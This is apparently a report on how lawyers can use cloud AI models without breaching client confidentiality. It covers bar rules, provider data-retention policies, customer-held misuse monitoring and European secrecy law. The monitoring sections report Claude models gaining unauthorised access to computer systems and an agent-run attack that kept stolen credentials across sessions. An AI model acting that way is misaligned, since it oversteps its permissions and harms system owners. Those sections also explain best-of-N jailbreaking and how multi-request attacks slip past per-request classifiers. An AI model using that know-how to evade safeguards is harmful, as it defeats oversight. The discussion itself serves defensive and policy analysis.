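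The same argument counts against a general duty to self-host, since a server of one's own is another, more expensive tier. But Leben judges an extra safeguard by how much risk it removes and what it costs, so this test could favour a local model wherever a cheap one is good enough. For classified material, or sealed information whose release would do grave harm, Leben accepts that the only defensible choices may be enterprise-level protection or no AI. A well-secured local model would also be defensible.

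### Matching information to tools in Illinois

The Illinois ARDC's guide is more specific than the state opinions. It sorts tools into public, consumer, business and enterprise classes, mainly by their terms. Public tools require users to accept training on what they enter, while consumer tools typically let them opt out. Business and enterprise tools exclude training by default and by contract, and give the customer control over retention. Enterprise customers can also usually negotiate their own terms. The guide also sorts information into de-identified information, confidential information, and sensitive personal information such as medical records and financial accounts.

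The guide then gives an example of how a lawyer might match types of information to types of AI tool. De-identified information can go into an enterprise tool without restriction, and into a consumer or business tool if clients receive notice and a chance to opt out. For a public tool, the Illinois ARDC still advises informed consent. The lawyer never puts confidential information into a public tool, but may put it into a business or enterprise tool with notice and a chance to opt out. A consumer tool might be acceptable if the lawyer turns off training, uses the other available security settings and gets informed consent. Sensitive personal information stays out of public and consumer tools, and can go into a business tool that lacks some enterprise safeguards only with the client's written consent.

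The merger memo would count as confidential information, so in the Illinois example the lawyer could send it to a business-class provider after telling the client about the tool, without waiting for an explicit yes. The Illinois ARDC defends this by noting that Rule 1.6 has not usually required consent when a lawyer's outside vendor processes client information, and it finds it plausible that the same should hold for AI. It compares its approach to Illinois's health records exchange, where the responsible authority chose notice and a right to opt out because individual consent forms were more burdensome. The analogy is imperfect because patients' records in such an exchange go to people who treat them, while a client gains nothing from a provider's staff being able to read a prompt. The Illinois ARDC insists that consent is an extra safeguard and not a way to shift the risk to the client,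 so a client's signature does not excuse a poor choice of tool.

Clients may not always be able to opt out of AI. If a cloud platform such as Microsoft 365 builds AI into its basic functions, the AI might process all of a firm's documents. The Illinois ARDC accepts that a lawyer could then reasonably decide not to offer an opt-out and focus on enterprise-level safeguards instead. Clients therefore have a weaker right to refuse AI when it has access to more of the firm's documents.

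A provider's suitability also depends largely on how long it keeps data. The Illinois ARDC reviewed several large providers and concluded that they typically keep data for 30 days by default. It calls zero data retention (ZDR) the ideal setting and warns that a business-class tool without it may be unsuitable for sensitive personal information, especially if the client has not consented. Providers can still keep misuse logs under ZDR. Turning these off requires a separate request, and some providers do so for approved accounts. The Illinois ARDC does not treat misuse monitoring as improper in itself. Its checklist of contract terms allows providers to use customer data to prevent abuse, subject to any tighter limits that come with ZDR.

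Lawyers who use a model through a legal application cannot make these requests themselves, so the Illinois ARDC tells them to find out which model the application uses and to get written assurances that cover both the application's vendor and the model's provider. Thomson Reuters, for example, discloses that its legal assistant CoCounsel processes interactions with OpenAI's and Google's models in the United States. The ARDC also tells lawyers to check whether customers share equipment. Sharing is cheaper but raises the risk of data leaking between customers, so isolated systems are better for highly sensitive material.

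The Illinois ARDC's general rule is that confidential information should not go into a tool that allows training on it. The ARDC cites a 2021 study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got an early OpenAI model to reproduce personal details word for word, including some that appeared in only one training document.

The Illinois ARDC's guide says self-hosted models give the most control over storage, processing and retention, and can be a safe option for highly sensitive information. But it grades them on the same scale as outside tools. An enterprise-grade installation has written policies and regular security assessments that specifically cover the AI. A model that someone with little security experience runs on personal equipment with default settings gets the lowest grade, along with consumer tools. By this standard, a lawyer who moves medical records from a business-class service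 to such a setup makes them less safe. The ARDC also knows of cases in which people downloaded malicious models from widely used distribution sites. It says a firm should treat a self-hosted model as critical infrastructure or not run one.

### Whether lawyers can check what a provider does

All of this guidance assumes that a lawyer can find out how a provider handles a prompt. Needham argues that this is virtually impossible because the relevant technical information is proprietary. The D.C. Bar, for example, suggests that lawyers ask whether the provider or other strangers will see what they enter, and whether later answers could reveal it. A provider can answer both questions, but the average lawyer cannot verify the answers. Customers also cannot see whether a provider that promises zero retention has deleted their data.

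Needham's best example is Kentucky's opinion, which requires lawyers to ensure that a provider uses and retains client information securely. The opinion suggests that a written promise from the provider may be enough, but concedes that even then it may be impossible to determine whether the information stayed confidential. The Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations set a harder requirement in their joint opinion, asking lawyers to ensure that the data used to train a model is accurate, unbiased and ethically sourced, which no customer of a major provider could do. Patent lawyers face the same difficulty, because they risk breaking export-control rules if a tool sends an unpublished invention to servers abroad.

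The objection is strongest against states that tell lawyers to "ensure" a tool's security, among them New Jersey, Florida and the District of Columbia. Michigan, Missouri and Virginia require only reasonable steps to assess it, which is closer to Rule 1.6 itself. Leben's reading of the rule removes much of the difficulty, since a rule that allows some remaining risk cannot require proof that a provider keeps its word. Under Opinion 512, lawyers should, as a baseline, read a tool's terms and policies or consult someone who has, though Needham acknowledges that this is quite different from finding out exactly how the tool operates. But even the states with milder wording do not say how much checking is enough, so a careful lawyer cannot know in advance whether a disciplinary body would be satisfied.

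The Illinois ARDC would have lawyers rely on independently verified audits, which it expects business and enterprise providers to publish, against recognised security standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These are a reasonable substitute for a lawyer's own inspection, which would be of little use. Audits are weaker evidence for the promises that matter most for confidentiality, because an audit of a company's general security controls does not necessarily show that it deleted one firm's prompts or that nobody read them.

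Needham proposes that legal regulators investigate AI tools, with help from non-profit organisations or technical consultants, and does not conclude that lawyers should run their own models. Until regulators do this, ethics committees should specify which checks are sufficient or point lawyers to a regularly updated resource. Contracts should at least require zero retention and forbid the provider to use a lawyer's input without approval. Investigations by regulators would help small firms most, because one investigation could serve every lawyer in a state. But a state disciplinary body has authority over lawyers, not over OpenAI or Anthropic, so regulators may struggle to get access to systems that providers keep secret. Needham also concedes that descriptions of these tools go out of date quickly.

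Self-hosting does not fully escape the objection either. The Illinois ARDC tells firms that run their own models to confirm that nobody has tampered with the model's files and to watch the system for suspicious activity. The average lawyer can no more do this unaided than audit a data centre. But a lawyer who does not understand a downloaded model can still disconnect the machine from the internet so that the memo cannot leave it. A provider's customer has no equivalent precaution except not sending the memo.

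## The case for provider monitoring, and for leaving the records with the customer

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, a provider's software has to check each request for misuse in isolation, because no earlier requests remain to compare it with. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that this gave too little protection for its most capable models, and it required customers with ZDR agreements to give up ZDR when using those models. Many objected. By September OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced versions of customer-held monitoring, in which the provider's software looks for misuse in records that stay under the customer's control.

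### The June rule

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology, and Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. The rule changed nothing for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. It affected only organisations with zero retention, which tend to have the strictest duties of secrecy.

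Such an organisation could confine the change to one workspace, a compartment of its account with its own settings. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, an administrator switches retention on and accepts extra terms. Fable then works in that workspace, while the others keep zero retention. A law firm could send published judgments to Fable from one workspace and client documents to an older model from another, provided every lawyer always picked the right workspace.

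Anthropic also limited who could read the stored text. In the June version, no employee could open a conversation unless software had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Even then, only a small group of approved reviewers could open it, using tools that blocked copying and downloading. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep it.

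The current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is looser in several places. A flag for "potential harm" is now enough to allow access, and it is only one example of a reason for doing so. The document no longer includes the sentence about tools that block copying. Anthropic may also keep text for longer than 30 days because its software flagged it, even if no one is investigating. These changes are small for most businesses but matter more to a criminal defence practice.

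### What a single request does not show

Anthropic mainly argues that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. Its example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of working, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 300 attempts will succeed at least once about 78% of the time. Software that checks each request and then discards it treats the 300th attempt exactly like the first.

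That example does not require stored text, though. A provider could count how many of an account's requests its classifiers had flagged, and Anthropic already keeps classifier results under zero retention. Attacks whose parts all look harmless make a better case for storing text. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described one to reporters, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A classifier might pass both, so the provider would have no flags to count. Only a system that holds the content of both conversations, or a fairly detailed description of it, can connect them.

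Attackers work across sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

A law firm is unlikely to run such an operation, but someone else might run one from a law firm's account. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse Anthropic had seen involved stolen business credentials, which are hard to spot without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. This is probably the argument that should persuade professionals most, because an intruder who can use the firm's login may also be able to reach its files. Monitoring can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions,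 for instance by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Context can also clear a user of suspicion. A question about detonators looks alarming on its own, but if it comes in a month of questions about the same indictment, the user is probably a defence lawyer. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists reducing false alarms among the purposes Anthropic gave for the rule. The difficulty for a lawyer is that software or a person has to read the month of questions to find this out.

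### Customers object, and Anthropic retreats

Few organisations refused in public. The most prominent was Microsoft, which sells Claude models through its own cloud. The blog TokenKarma relays a report by The Verge that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention rule and left it out of the internal model menu in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. The other Claude models stayed on the menu, so Microsoft's staff fell back on older models from the same developer rather than local ones.

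Forrester worried instead that safety monitoring and government visibility had become "adjacent concepts", because the 30 days matched a White House executive order with a voluntary framework for sharing new models with the government before release. The link is weak, since the order as Forrester describes it covers models, not customers' prompts. But courts can order the disclosure of stored prompts regardless of the executive order.

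In a mid-August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. It kept the rule because it considered retention essential for catching attacks that span several requests. OpenAI previewed its alternative on 19 August. A day later, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses hold the records in their own cloud accounts, as Popular AI (2026) recounts in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*. Anthropic confirmed the plan on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from businesses that could not use the models with sensitive information.

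That article's headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention by Anthropic is still the default for these models, including Fable 5.2, which followed in November. Only eligible customers got an exemption. Until the new system was ready, they could use Fable with zero retention, so from September Anthropic offered to do without records that it had called essential a few weeks earlier. To limit the risk, Anthropic restricts the exemption to customers' own internal business applications, keeps its real-time classifiers running on all traffic, and may withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse. Presumably Anthropic thinks that a bank it has vetted, using the model internally, is unlikely to be the source of an attack. If so, the same is true of a vetted law firm, and the argument for storing its prompts with the provider is weaker than the June rule implied.

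### Two ways to monitor without holding the records

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on its new design. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the center's president, Scott DePasquale, said they had defined who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when "a human is ever permitted to look". The table compares the June rule and the two designs that followed on roughly those points.

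| | Anthropic's 30-day default | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, with ZDR | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records sit | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company that runs the model | On infrastructure the customer controls | In the customer's own account with a cloud company |
| Who controls the keys | The company holding the records; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
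| What software reads | All prompts and answers | Related prompts and answers, together | A rolling window of prompts and answers |
| What a flag sends, and to whom | The flagged text becomes open to reviewers | Category and severity to OpenAI; the full alert to the customer | A case file without prompts or answers, to the customer |
| Who can read the flagged text | Approved reviewers at Anthropic, or at AWS on its Bedrock service | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's only if the customer shares it | The customer's staff |

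Suppose a thief has the login of an accountant at a firm that uses OpenAI's models under Private Safety Processing. On Monday the thief asks about a known weakness in a payroll program, and on Thursday asks how to open a remote connection that security software will not detect. Each request passes the usual checks. OpenAI's software then reads the prompts and answers together in the firm's own storage and detects the pattern. OpenAI receives a signal giving the type and severity of the activity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. The firm gets the full alert and can look up what the thief typed. If the alert is wrong, the firm can appeal by choosing to show OpenAI the relevant text.

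OpenAI also announced a version that keeps the records on its own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In August The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical detail was not yet public. OpenAI promised a white paper for September. Its developer documentation now refers customers to one of the paper's appendices, so the paper has since appeared.

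That documentation is less reassuring than the August preview. OpenAI reserves the right to declare a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after notifying them in writing. It can then move them to Private Retention, which keeps their content in encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure and bars staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it can impose Safety Retention, under which staff may read whatever the classifiers flag. A law firm with a zero-retention contract should make sure these notices reach someone who can stop lawyers from using the model for client work.

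Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards differ mainly in what happens after the software flags a customer's traffic. The software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. When it finds a pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team collects the case from the customer's own storage or through an API, and can feed it into the system it already uses for security alerts. The case contains neither prompts nor answers, so the team must look those up in the stored records. Wells Fargo described the arrangement as keeping custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

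Anthropic's announcement covers only the signals that go to customers, so what the company learns from a flag is less clear than in OpenAI's scheme. Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, and a customer should ask what could lead to a suspension.

Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. These servers are rented cloud storage rather than machines in the customer's office. Pogorelec describes the release as a public beta and lists Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage as the options, with support for Microsoft's Foundry service still to come. The customer pays for the storage, which should cost little for ordinary text. If a firm sends 50,000 requests a day, and each request and its answer together take up 20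 kilobytes, a month of records comes to about 30 gigabytes. Agents that read whole document collections would produce far more.

Storage in the customer's account, encryption under the customer's keys, and fully automated review are all optional. If a firm turns on the first two but overlooks the third, someone at the provider might still read a flagged prompt, which is the risk that started the dispute.

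When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's AI service, or through Google's equivalent, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its systems. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps no Fable 5 or 5.1 traffic from customers eligible for Anthropic's programme until 31 December 2026. After that it will keep all of this traffic for up to 30 days, as it already does for other customers, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic, and eligible customers can ask it to keep none.

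Small practices may not get any of this. Completing the application form in Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* does not guarantee access, and OpenAI's scheme is for approved business and API customers, not ChatGPT Plus or Pro users. A solo practitioner might get the benefit through legal software, since Anthropic lets some products built on Claude offer zero retention to their eligible customers and is working to support more.

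### Fifty innocent prompts a day

Customer-held monitoring changes who reads the false alarms, and there are likely to be many. As an invented example, suppose a firm's 2,000 people each send 25 requests a day, 50,000 in total, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent requests, which would be a good error rate for most classifiers. That produces about 50 false alarms a day, or 1,500 a month. At five minutes each, they take a little over four hours a day to read.

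Almost every flag will be wrong, because real misuse at such a firm is rare. If an intruder sent five harmful requests in one day and the software caught four, the reviewer would have 54 items to read, 50 of them innocent. On a day without an intruder, every flagged item would be innocent. The innocent items come disproportionately from the lawyers who handle murders, drug cases, hacking and chemical spills, and much of the text in them is probably privileged.

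Monitoring patterns instead of single requests produces fewer alarms, but each one exposes more text. Suppose the software scores each of the 2,000 people once a day on their last 30 days of activity, with the same error rate. It would raise only two false alarms a day, but each would cover up to 750 requests. A reviewer who reads everything may then see 1,500 requests a day, compared with 50 when single requests are monitored. A Safety Case that describes the pattern precisely could greatly reduce that number, and whether it does will probably determine how intrusive the system is in practice.

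Under the June rule, approved reviewers at Anthropic could open these items. Anthropic still thinks human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear mistakes, but customers told it that the reviewers had to be their own staff because they had rules on who may see certain material. Anthropic's examples included privileged legal documents. In-house review is an improvement for lawyers, because a security analyst employed by the firm owes its clients a duty of confidentiality that Anthropic's reviewers do not.

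Leaving the records with the customer helps less inside a firm that acts for competing clients. The analyst who clears flags sees prompts from both sides of an information barrier that the firm has promised to maintain. The firm needs to treat that analyst like the few people who already see everything, such as those who check new cases for conflicts of interest, and to keep the log away from everyone else. A solo practitioner with no security team has no one independent to review alerts, so an alert about a suspicious account goes to the person whose account it is.

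Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said that zero retention had shifted the burden of investigating rather than removed it. Gogia described the August dispute as a disagreement over evidence, in which Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and the customer to hold the case. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position, and a customer that accepts either design takes on the investigating, which many professional firms have never had to do.

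### The provider's software still reads everything

In both designs, a program that the customer did not write and cannot examine scans every prompt and answer. This is probably acceptable under the American approach. Software has long scanned lawyers' email for spam and viruses, and the ABA objected to certain AI tools because of what their answers might reveal to others. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not train its models or classifiers on the monitored records.

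The signal itself can still reveal confidential information, though. If a two-person firm has one client charged with making explosives, OpenAI can infer from a high-severity weapons alert on that firm's account roughly what the firm is working on and when. The duty of confidentiality covers that information too. The alert reveals much less than the text would, but a firm that promises its clients no disclosure at all should know about it.

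A provider that cannot see the text also has trouble correcting its own mistakes. Suppose OpenAI's software misreads a defence team's work and OpenAI restricts the account in the week before a trial. The quickest way to restore access is to show OpenAI what the lawyers wrote, but they need the client's permission to do that. The client would have to choose between protecting the material and letting the lawyers use their usual tools. For this reason alone, firms that depend on one provider for urgent work need a second provider or a local model.

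Gogia considered such monitoring feasible and thought the hard part was verifying it. Customers who keep the records in their own storage can check more than they can under ordinary zero retention. They set the access rules and keep the audit log, so they can see when the provider's software opened the records and how much it read, and they can cut off its access. They cannot see what the software did with the text after reading it.

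An independent auditor could examine that, but would need to test whether anything beyond the alert ever leaves, whether staff can get around the restriction, and whether the provider could change the program without telling anyone. Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions an audit of this kind. A large bank can demand one in its contract, but most law firms and medical practices can't, so they would benefit if the banks insisted that the report be published.

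### A log that did not exist before

Businesses with zero retention were unaffected by the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI because there were no logs of their use to preserve. Customer-held monitoring removes part of that advantage, because the provider still has no logs but the firm now has a complete record of what its staff asked and what the model answered. Popular AI argued in August that where a mandatory copy is kept is a separate question from whether one exists.

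The firm is still better placed than if the provider held the copy, because it can answer any demand for the records itself. But the records may be more revealing than the documents a firm usually keeps. A lawyer's prompts show which weaknesses in the client's case the lawyer worried about, and in what order. A firm that expects to be sued also generally has to stop deleting relevant documents, so it would have to keep any relevant records past the end of the rolling window. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, which should let a firm keep the period short, though it has to be long enough for the software to find patterns.

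Some countries give lawyers' offices special protection against police searches, but this may not help because the log sits in a rented data centre, where the CCBE doubts that those rules apply. An order could also go to the cloud company. Encrypting the log with the firm's own key is meant to ensure that company has nothing readable to hand over, but the monitoring only works if some program in the cloud can use the key. On Bedrock, Amazon runs both the storage and the monitoring, so the company that holds the encrypted records also operates the software that can decrypt them. A firm worried about secret orders to its cloud company gets less protection from this design than it would if Anthropic ran the software and another company stored the records.

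### Images that providers must report

Every version makes an exception for suspected child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible examples even under zero retention, because American law requires it to report apparent cases. On Bedrock, AWS may block the request, store and review the flagged content solely to determine what it is, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

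Few people would want this exception removed, and it will never affect most lawyers, bankers or accountants, but it may affect a paediatrician. If a doctor uploads a photograph of a rash on a small child's thigh and asks the model what it might be, the software could wrongly flag the picture as abuse. A stranger would then look at a patient's photograph, and the provider might file a report before anyone asked the doctor. Customer-held storage or keys would not prevent this, since the exception overrides both. Doctors and forensic experts who photograph children therefore have a better reason than most professionals to analyse images on their own machines, though that also removes a check that sometimes catches real abuse.

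### Hardware that the operator cannot inspect

Confidential computing, which processes data in hardware that shields it from the hardware's operator, could remove some of the need to trust the provider. The processor encrypts the memory a program uses, so an administrator who copies that memory gets only scrambled data. Before the customer sends anything, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a step called remote attestation. The customer's system releases the decryption key only if this fingerprint matches that of a program it has approved.

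Applied to monitoring, this would let a law firm confirm that the program reading its prompts is the one an auditor examined, and that nobody at OpenAI or Amazon has since altered it to copy text out. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues that such techniques give stronger guarantees than a policy alone, in a form outsiders can audit, and can support safety checks without routine human access. Tetali works for a provider and so is not a neutral judge, but the talk also lists open problems, including software updates, appeals and incident handling.

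Updates look like the most awkward of these for monitoring. Attackers change their methods, so the provider has to keep updating its detection software, and each update produces a new fingerprint. If the customer's system accepts every new version automatically, the check proves little, but if someone has to approve each version first, detection falls behind the attackers. The provider also has a reason to keep the software secret, because a published detector shows attackers what to avoid. Unless an auditor whom both sides trust has inspected the secret software, its fingerprint proves only that it hasn't changed.

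Neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions confidential computing, so customers should not assume they are getting it. A firm can ask for it separately when it rents a cloud machine to run an open-weight model. There it would prevent an administrator with high-level privileges from reading the machine's memory, the risk that worried the CCBE, without a monitoring program that needs constant updating.

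## What bars outside the United States and the courts require

Lawyers outside the United States have to fit these arrangements into their own rules on professional secrecy, and in Germany a breach can lead to prison. Bars in Europe, Canada and Australia have generally not required local models, but some of their conditions go beyond what a zero-retention contract with an American provider offers.

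### The CCBE's guides on AI and the cloud

The CCBE represents the bars of 45 countries, but its guides are advice and national rules take precedence. In its October guide on generative AI, the CCBE (2025) advises lawyers not to enter client data into such a tool without appropriate safeguards. Its examples include a provider's contractual duty to keep the data confidential, zero retention, a data protection agreement that limits use to the firm's own purposes, and running the AI locally or in a secured environment that the firm controls. A zero-retention service can therefore meet the guide, although the lawyer still has to judge whether the safeguards suit the matter.

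The CCBE warns that a provider's employees may see what lawyers enter, and that the provider may treat confidential text as ordinary data because it does not know the text is confidential. The CCBE asks less on consent than some American bars do. It says a lawyer should be open about using the tool with a client who would probably object or set conditions if they knew.

*Vers un barreau souverain* (Mahassen, Dana and Nioré, 2026), a digital strategy for the Paris bar, summarises the CCBE's cloud guidelines of February 2025 as demanding that lawyers keep control of their data. Lawyers remain responsible for data that a provider processes, so they should know who its subcontractors are, where it processes the data, and whether they can get the data back. Kiteworks' *How European Law Firms Can Preserve Legal Privilege and Client Confidentiality* reports a stricter condition, under which lawyers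 should check that a provider is not subject to foreign laws obliging it to hand over their data. Kiteworks sells encrypted file-sharing to law firms, so it benefits from a strict reading.

That condition, taken literally, would exclude OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and every other American provider, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, wherever they store it. But the CCBE's later AI guide accepts zero retention without excluding American companies, and recommends processing in Europe only where that is appropriate. In July 2025 the CCBE also told the European Commission that it had no position on whether there should be an EU-based cloud service. Its cloud guidelines therefore look more like a reason for caution with American providers than a ban on them.

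### Germany's criminal rule

Section 203 of the German Criminal Code makes it a crime for lawyers, doctors, tax advisers and some other professionals to reveal a client's secret without authority. The penalty is a fine or up to a year in prison. Parliament reformed the section in 2017, and lawyers may now reveal secrets to people who assist in their work, as far as needed to use their help, according to *Outsourcing von Anwaltskanzleien*, an article from the Munich bar (RAK München). Those assistants can be prosecuted if they leak what they learn, and so can a lawyer who failed to bind them to secrecy.

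The same reform added section 43e to the lawyers' statute, the BRAO, which sets the terms for hiring outside companies. The Hamburg bar's summary, *Inanspruchnahme von Dienstleistungen*, explains that a lawyer may give a provider access to secrets without the client's consent. The lawyer must choose the provider carefully, and the contract must bind the provider to secrecy and warn it of the criminal penalties. The contract must be in text form, but an email is enough. The law journal article *KI im Kanzleialltag* (2025) treats section 43e as the basis for using cloud-based AI in law firms.

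Section 43e limits a provider's access to what the service requires, but it does not require that the firm be unable to do the work itself. A German firm may therefore buy a summarising service even if it owns a server that could run a suitable local model. If the provider needs only the merger memo, the firm may not upload the whole deal file.

The contract must also bar the provider from learning secrets beyond what it needs to perform the contract. Staff review of flagged prompts fits this limit poorly, because it mainly protects the provider and the public rather than helping the lawyer. Zero retention without staff review largely avoids this problem, but the contract still needs the secrecy clause because the provider's machines receive the memo. A provider's standard terms are unlikely to mention German criminal law, so the lawyer will probably have to ask for a supplement.

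RAK München notes that, according to the parliamentary papers, all EU member states recognise lawyers' secrecy in principle. For providers in other countries, the lawyer has to examine case by case whether the protection is adequate. Storing data in Frankfurt may not remove the need for this check if the provider's American staff can open it.

Section 43e also requires the client's consent when a service directly serves a single case. A general AI subscription probably falls outside this rule because a firm uses it for all its clients. A firm that hired an AI company to search the documents of one merger would need the client's consent.

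These rules can also apply to local AI. RAK Düsseldorf's *Merkblatt zu § 43e BRAO* (2018) lists IT service companies among the providers that section 43e covers. A firm that hires an outside contractor to maintain its AI server therefore needs the same kind of contract with that contractor.

In Switzerland, Article 321 of the Criminal Code also protects professional secrecy. Burkhalter, Rolshoven and colleagues examined open-source AI under that article and data-protection law in *Das Potenzial von Open Source KI im Kontext von Datenschutz und Berufsgeheimnis* (2026). They worked with a group from the Bernese bar association that was looking for an AI tool for smaller firms. The study may encourage small firms to try open models, but it is not a professional rule.

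### France and European control

France has no dedicated statute on lawyers' use of cloud services, according to the International Bar Association's *Cloud computing and the challenges facing professional secrecy*. Lawyers rely on recommendations from the data-protection authority, the CCBE and the national council of bars (CNB). Mahassen and colleagues report that by May 2026 the CNB had adopted no formal doctrine on digital sovereignty, but had raised serious concerns about a planned version of Microsoft's Outlook that would send users' emails, attachments and login details through Microsoft's servers, even for accounts with other companies.

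The Paris strategy, which went to the bar's council in May 2026, does not rule out any technology on principle. Its draft definition of a "sovereign" tool requires hosting and operation in the EU, exclusive control by an entity established there, and processing of all data, including support data, within the EU. The council had not yet settled its doctrine, so Paris lawyers did not have to use tools that met this definition.

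The definition would not distinguish local models from vendor-run ones. A French company could run a model for hundreds of law firms from a French data centre and qualify. An open-weight model that a firm runs on machines rented from Amazon in Paris probably would not, because an American company controls the hardware. Zero retention makes no difference, since it limits what a provider keeps but not which country's courts can give it orders.

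European ownership does not fully protect data either. Kiteworks describes an Ontario court order that required the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to produce data stored in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud had argued that this would break French law.

Mahassen and colleagues caution that encryption does not release a provider from a legal duty to hand over data. Kiteworks replies that a provider without the keys has nothing readable to give. This works for stored files, but a model has to read a prompt to answer it, and an order could require the provider to start recording at that point. Running the model on a machine in the lawyer's office avoids the provider, and French law may also protect that machine better. The International Bar Association's article warns that the Code of Criminal Procedure appears to bar investigators from using one data-collection technique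 on computers in a lawyer's office, but that they might be able to use it at an outside host.

### Britain, Ireland, Canada and Australia

The Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, warns in *Cloud computing* (2023) that a provider holding the encryption keys can read a barrister's files and may have to hand them over. It suggests encrypting files before uploading them, but that does not work for prompts to an AI model.

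The Bar Council updated its separate guidance on generative AI in November 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells thinks the update nudges barristers towards private, enterprise-style tools, which large commercial chambers can afford more easily than barristers who depend on public funding. A cheap local model might narrow that gap, but only for barristers who can keep it secure. The Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) base their advice on the obligations already in the society's guide to professional conduct.

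*Cloud computing*, guidance from LIANS, which insures lawyers in Nova Scotia, Canada, says that large providers are unlikely to help small practices with due diligence. It suggests asking the provider to complete an optional checklist from the provincial bar. The lawyer can then assess the answers against a second, annotated checklist.

One of the most specific rules in Australia is Practice Note 23, which the Supreme Court of New South Wales issued in January 2025. It forbids entering material into a generative AI system without appropriate safeguards if another party produced the material under subpoena or a statute bars its publication. One example of a safeguard, according to *A survey of guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence*, is preventing the system's maker from training on the material. The note allows AI-written chronologies and summaries but forbids using generative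 AI to draft witness statements. That ban also covers locally run models, because it does not depend on who receives the data. Singapore's courts have had a guide to generative AI for court users since October 2024.

| Authority | Outside provider allowed? | Main conditions | Can the provider's staff read the material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCBE, AI guide, October 2025 | Yes | Safeguards such as confidentiality terms, zero retention or a data protection agreement | The guide warns that they may |
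| CCBE, cloud guidelines, February 2025 | Yes | Know the subcontractors, locations and foreign laws that apply | The lawyer must find out |
| Germany, sections 203 and 43e | Yes, usually without client consent | Careful choice, secrecy contract with a criminal warning, adequate protection abroad | Only as far as the contract requires |
| Paris bar, strategy of May 2026 | Yes | No formal doctrine yet; prefers European solutions where possible | No specific rule |
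| Bar Council, cloud note, 2023 | Yes | Consider encrypting files first | Yes, if the provider holds the keys |
| Nova Scotia, LIANS advice | Yes | Due diligence, with an optional checklist | Left to the lawyer's checks |
| New South Wales, Practice Note 23 | Yes, with limits on certain material | Safeguards, such as a ban on training | Depends on the safeguards |

A service that retains no data and does not train on it would meet the CCBE's AI guide and should meet the New South Wales condition. In Germany, the firm also needs the secrecy clause and has to check the foreign law. American jurisdiction remains a concern in every case, but using a European provider could largely resolve it. None of these texts requires a local model, although a lawyer worried about foreign court orders or a police search has good reason to prefer one.

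### Heppner and the consumer chatbot

Bar rules govern lawyers' conduct, but courts decide whether a communication stays privileged. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, held that privilege did not protect a person's exchanges with a public AI platform about a pending criminal investigation. This appeared to be the first American ruling on the question. The judge announced the decision on 10 February and published the reasons a week later.

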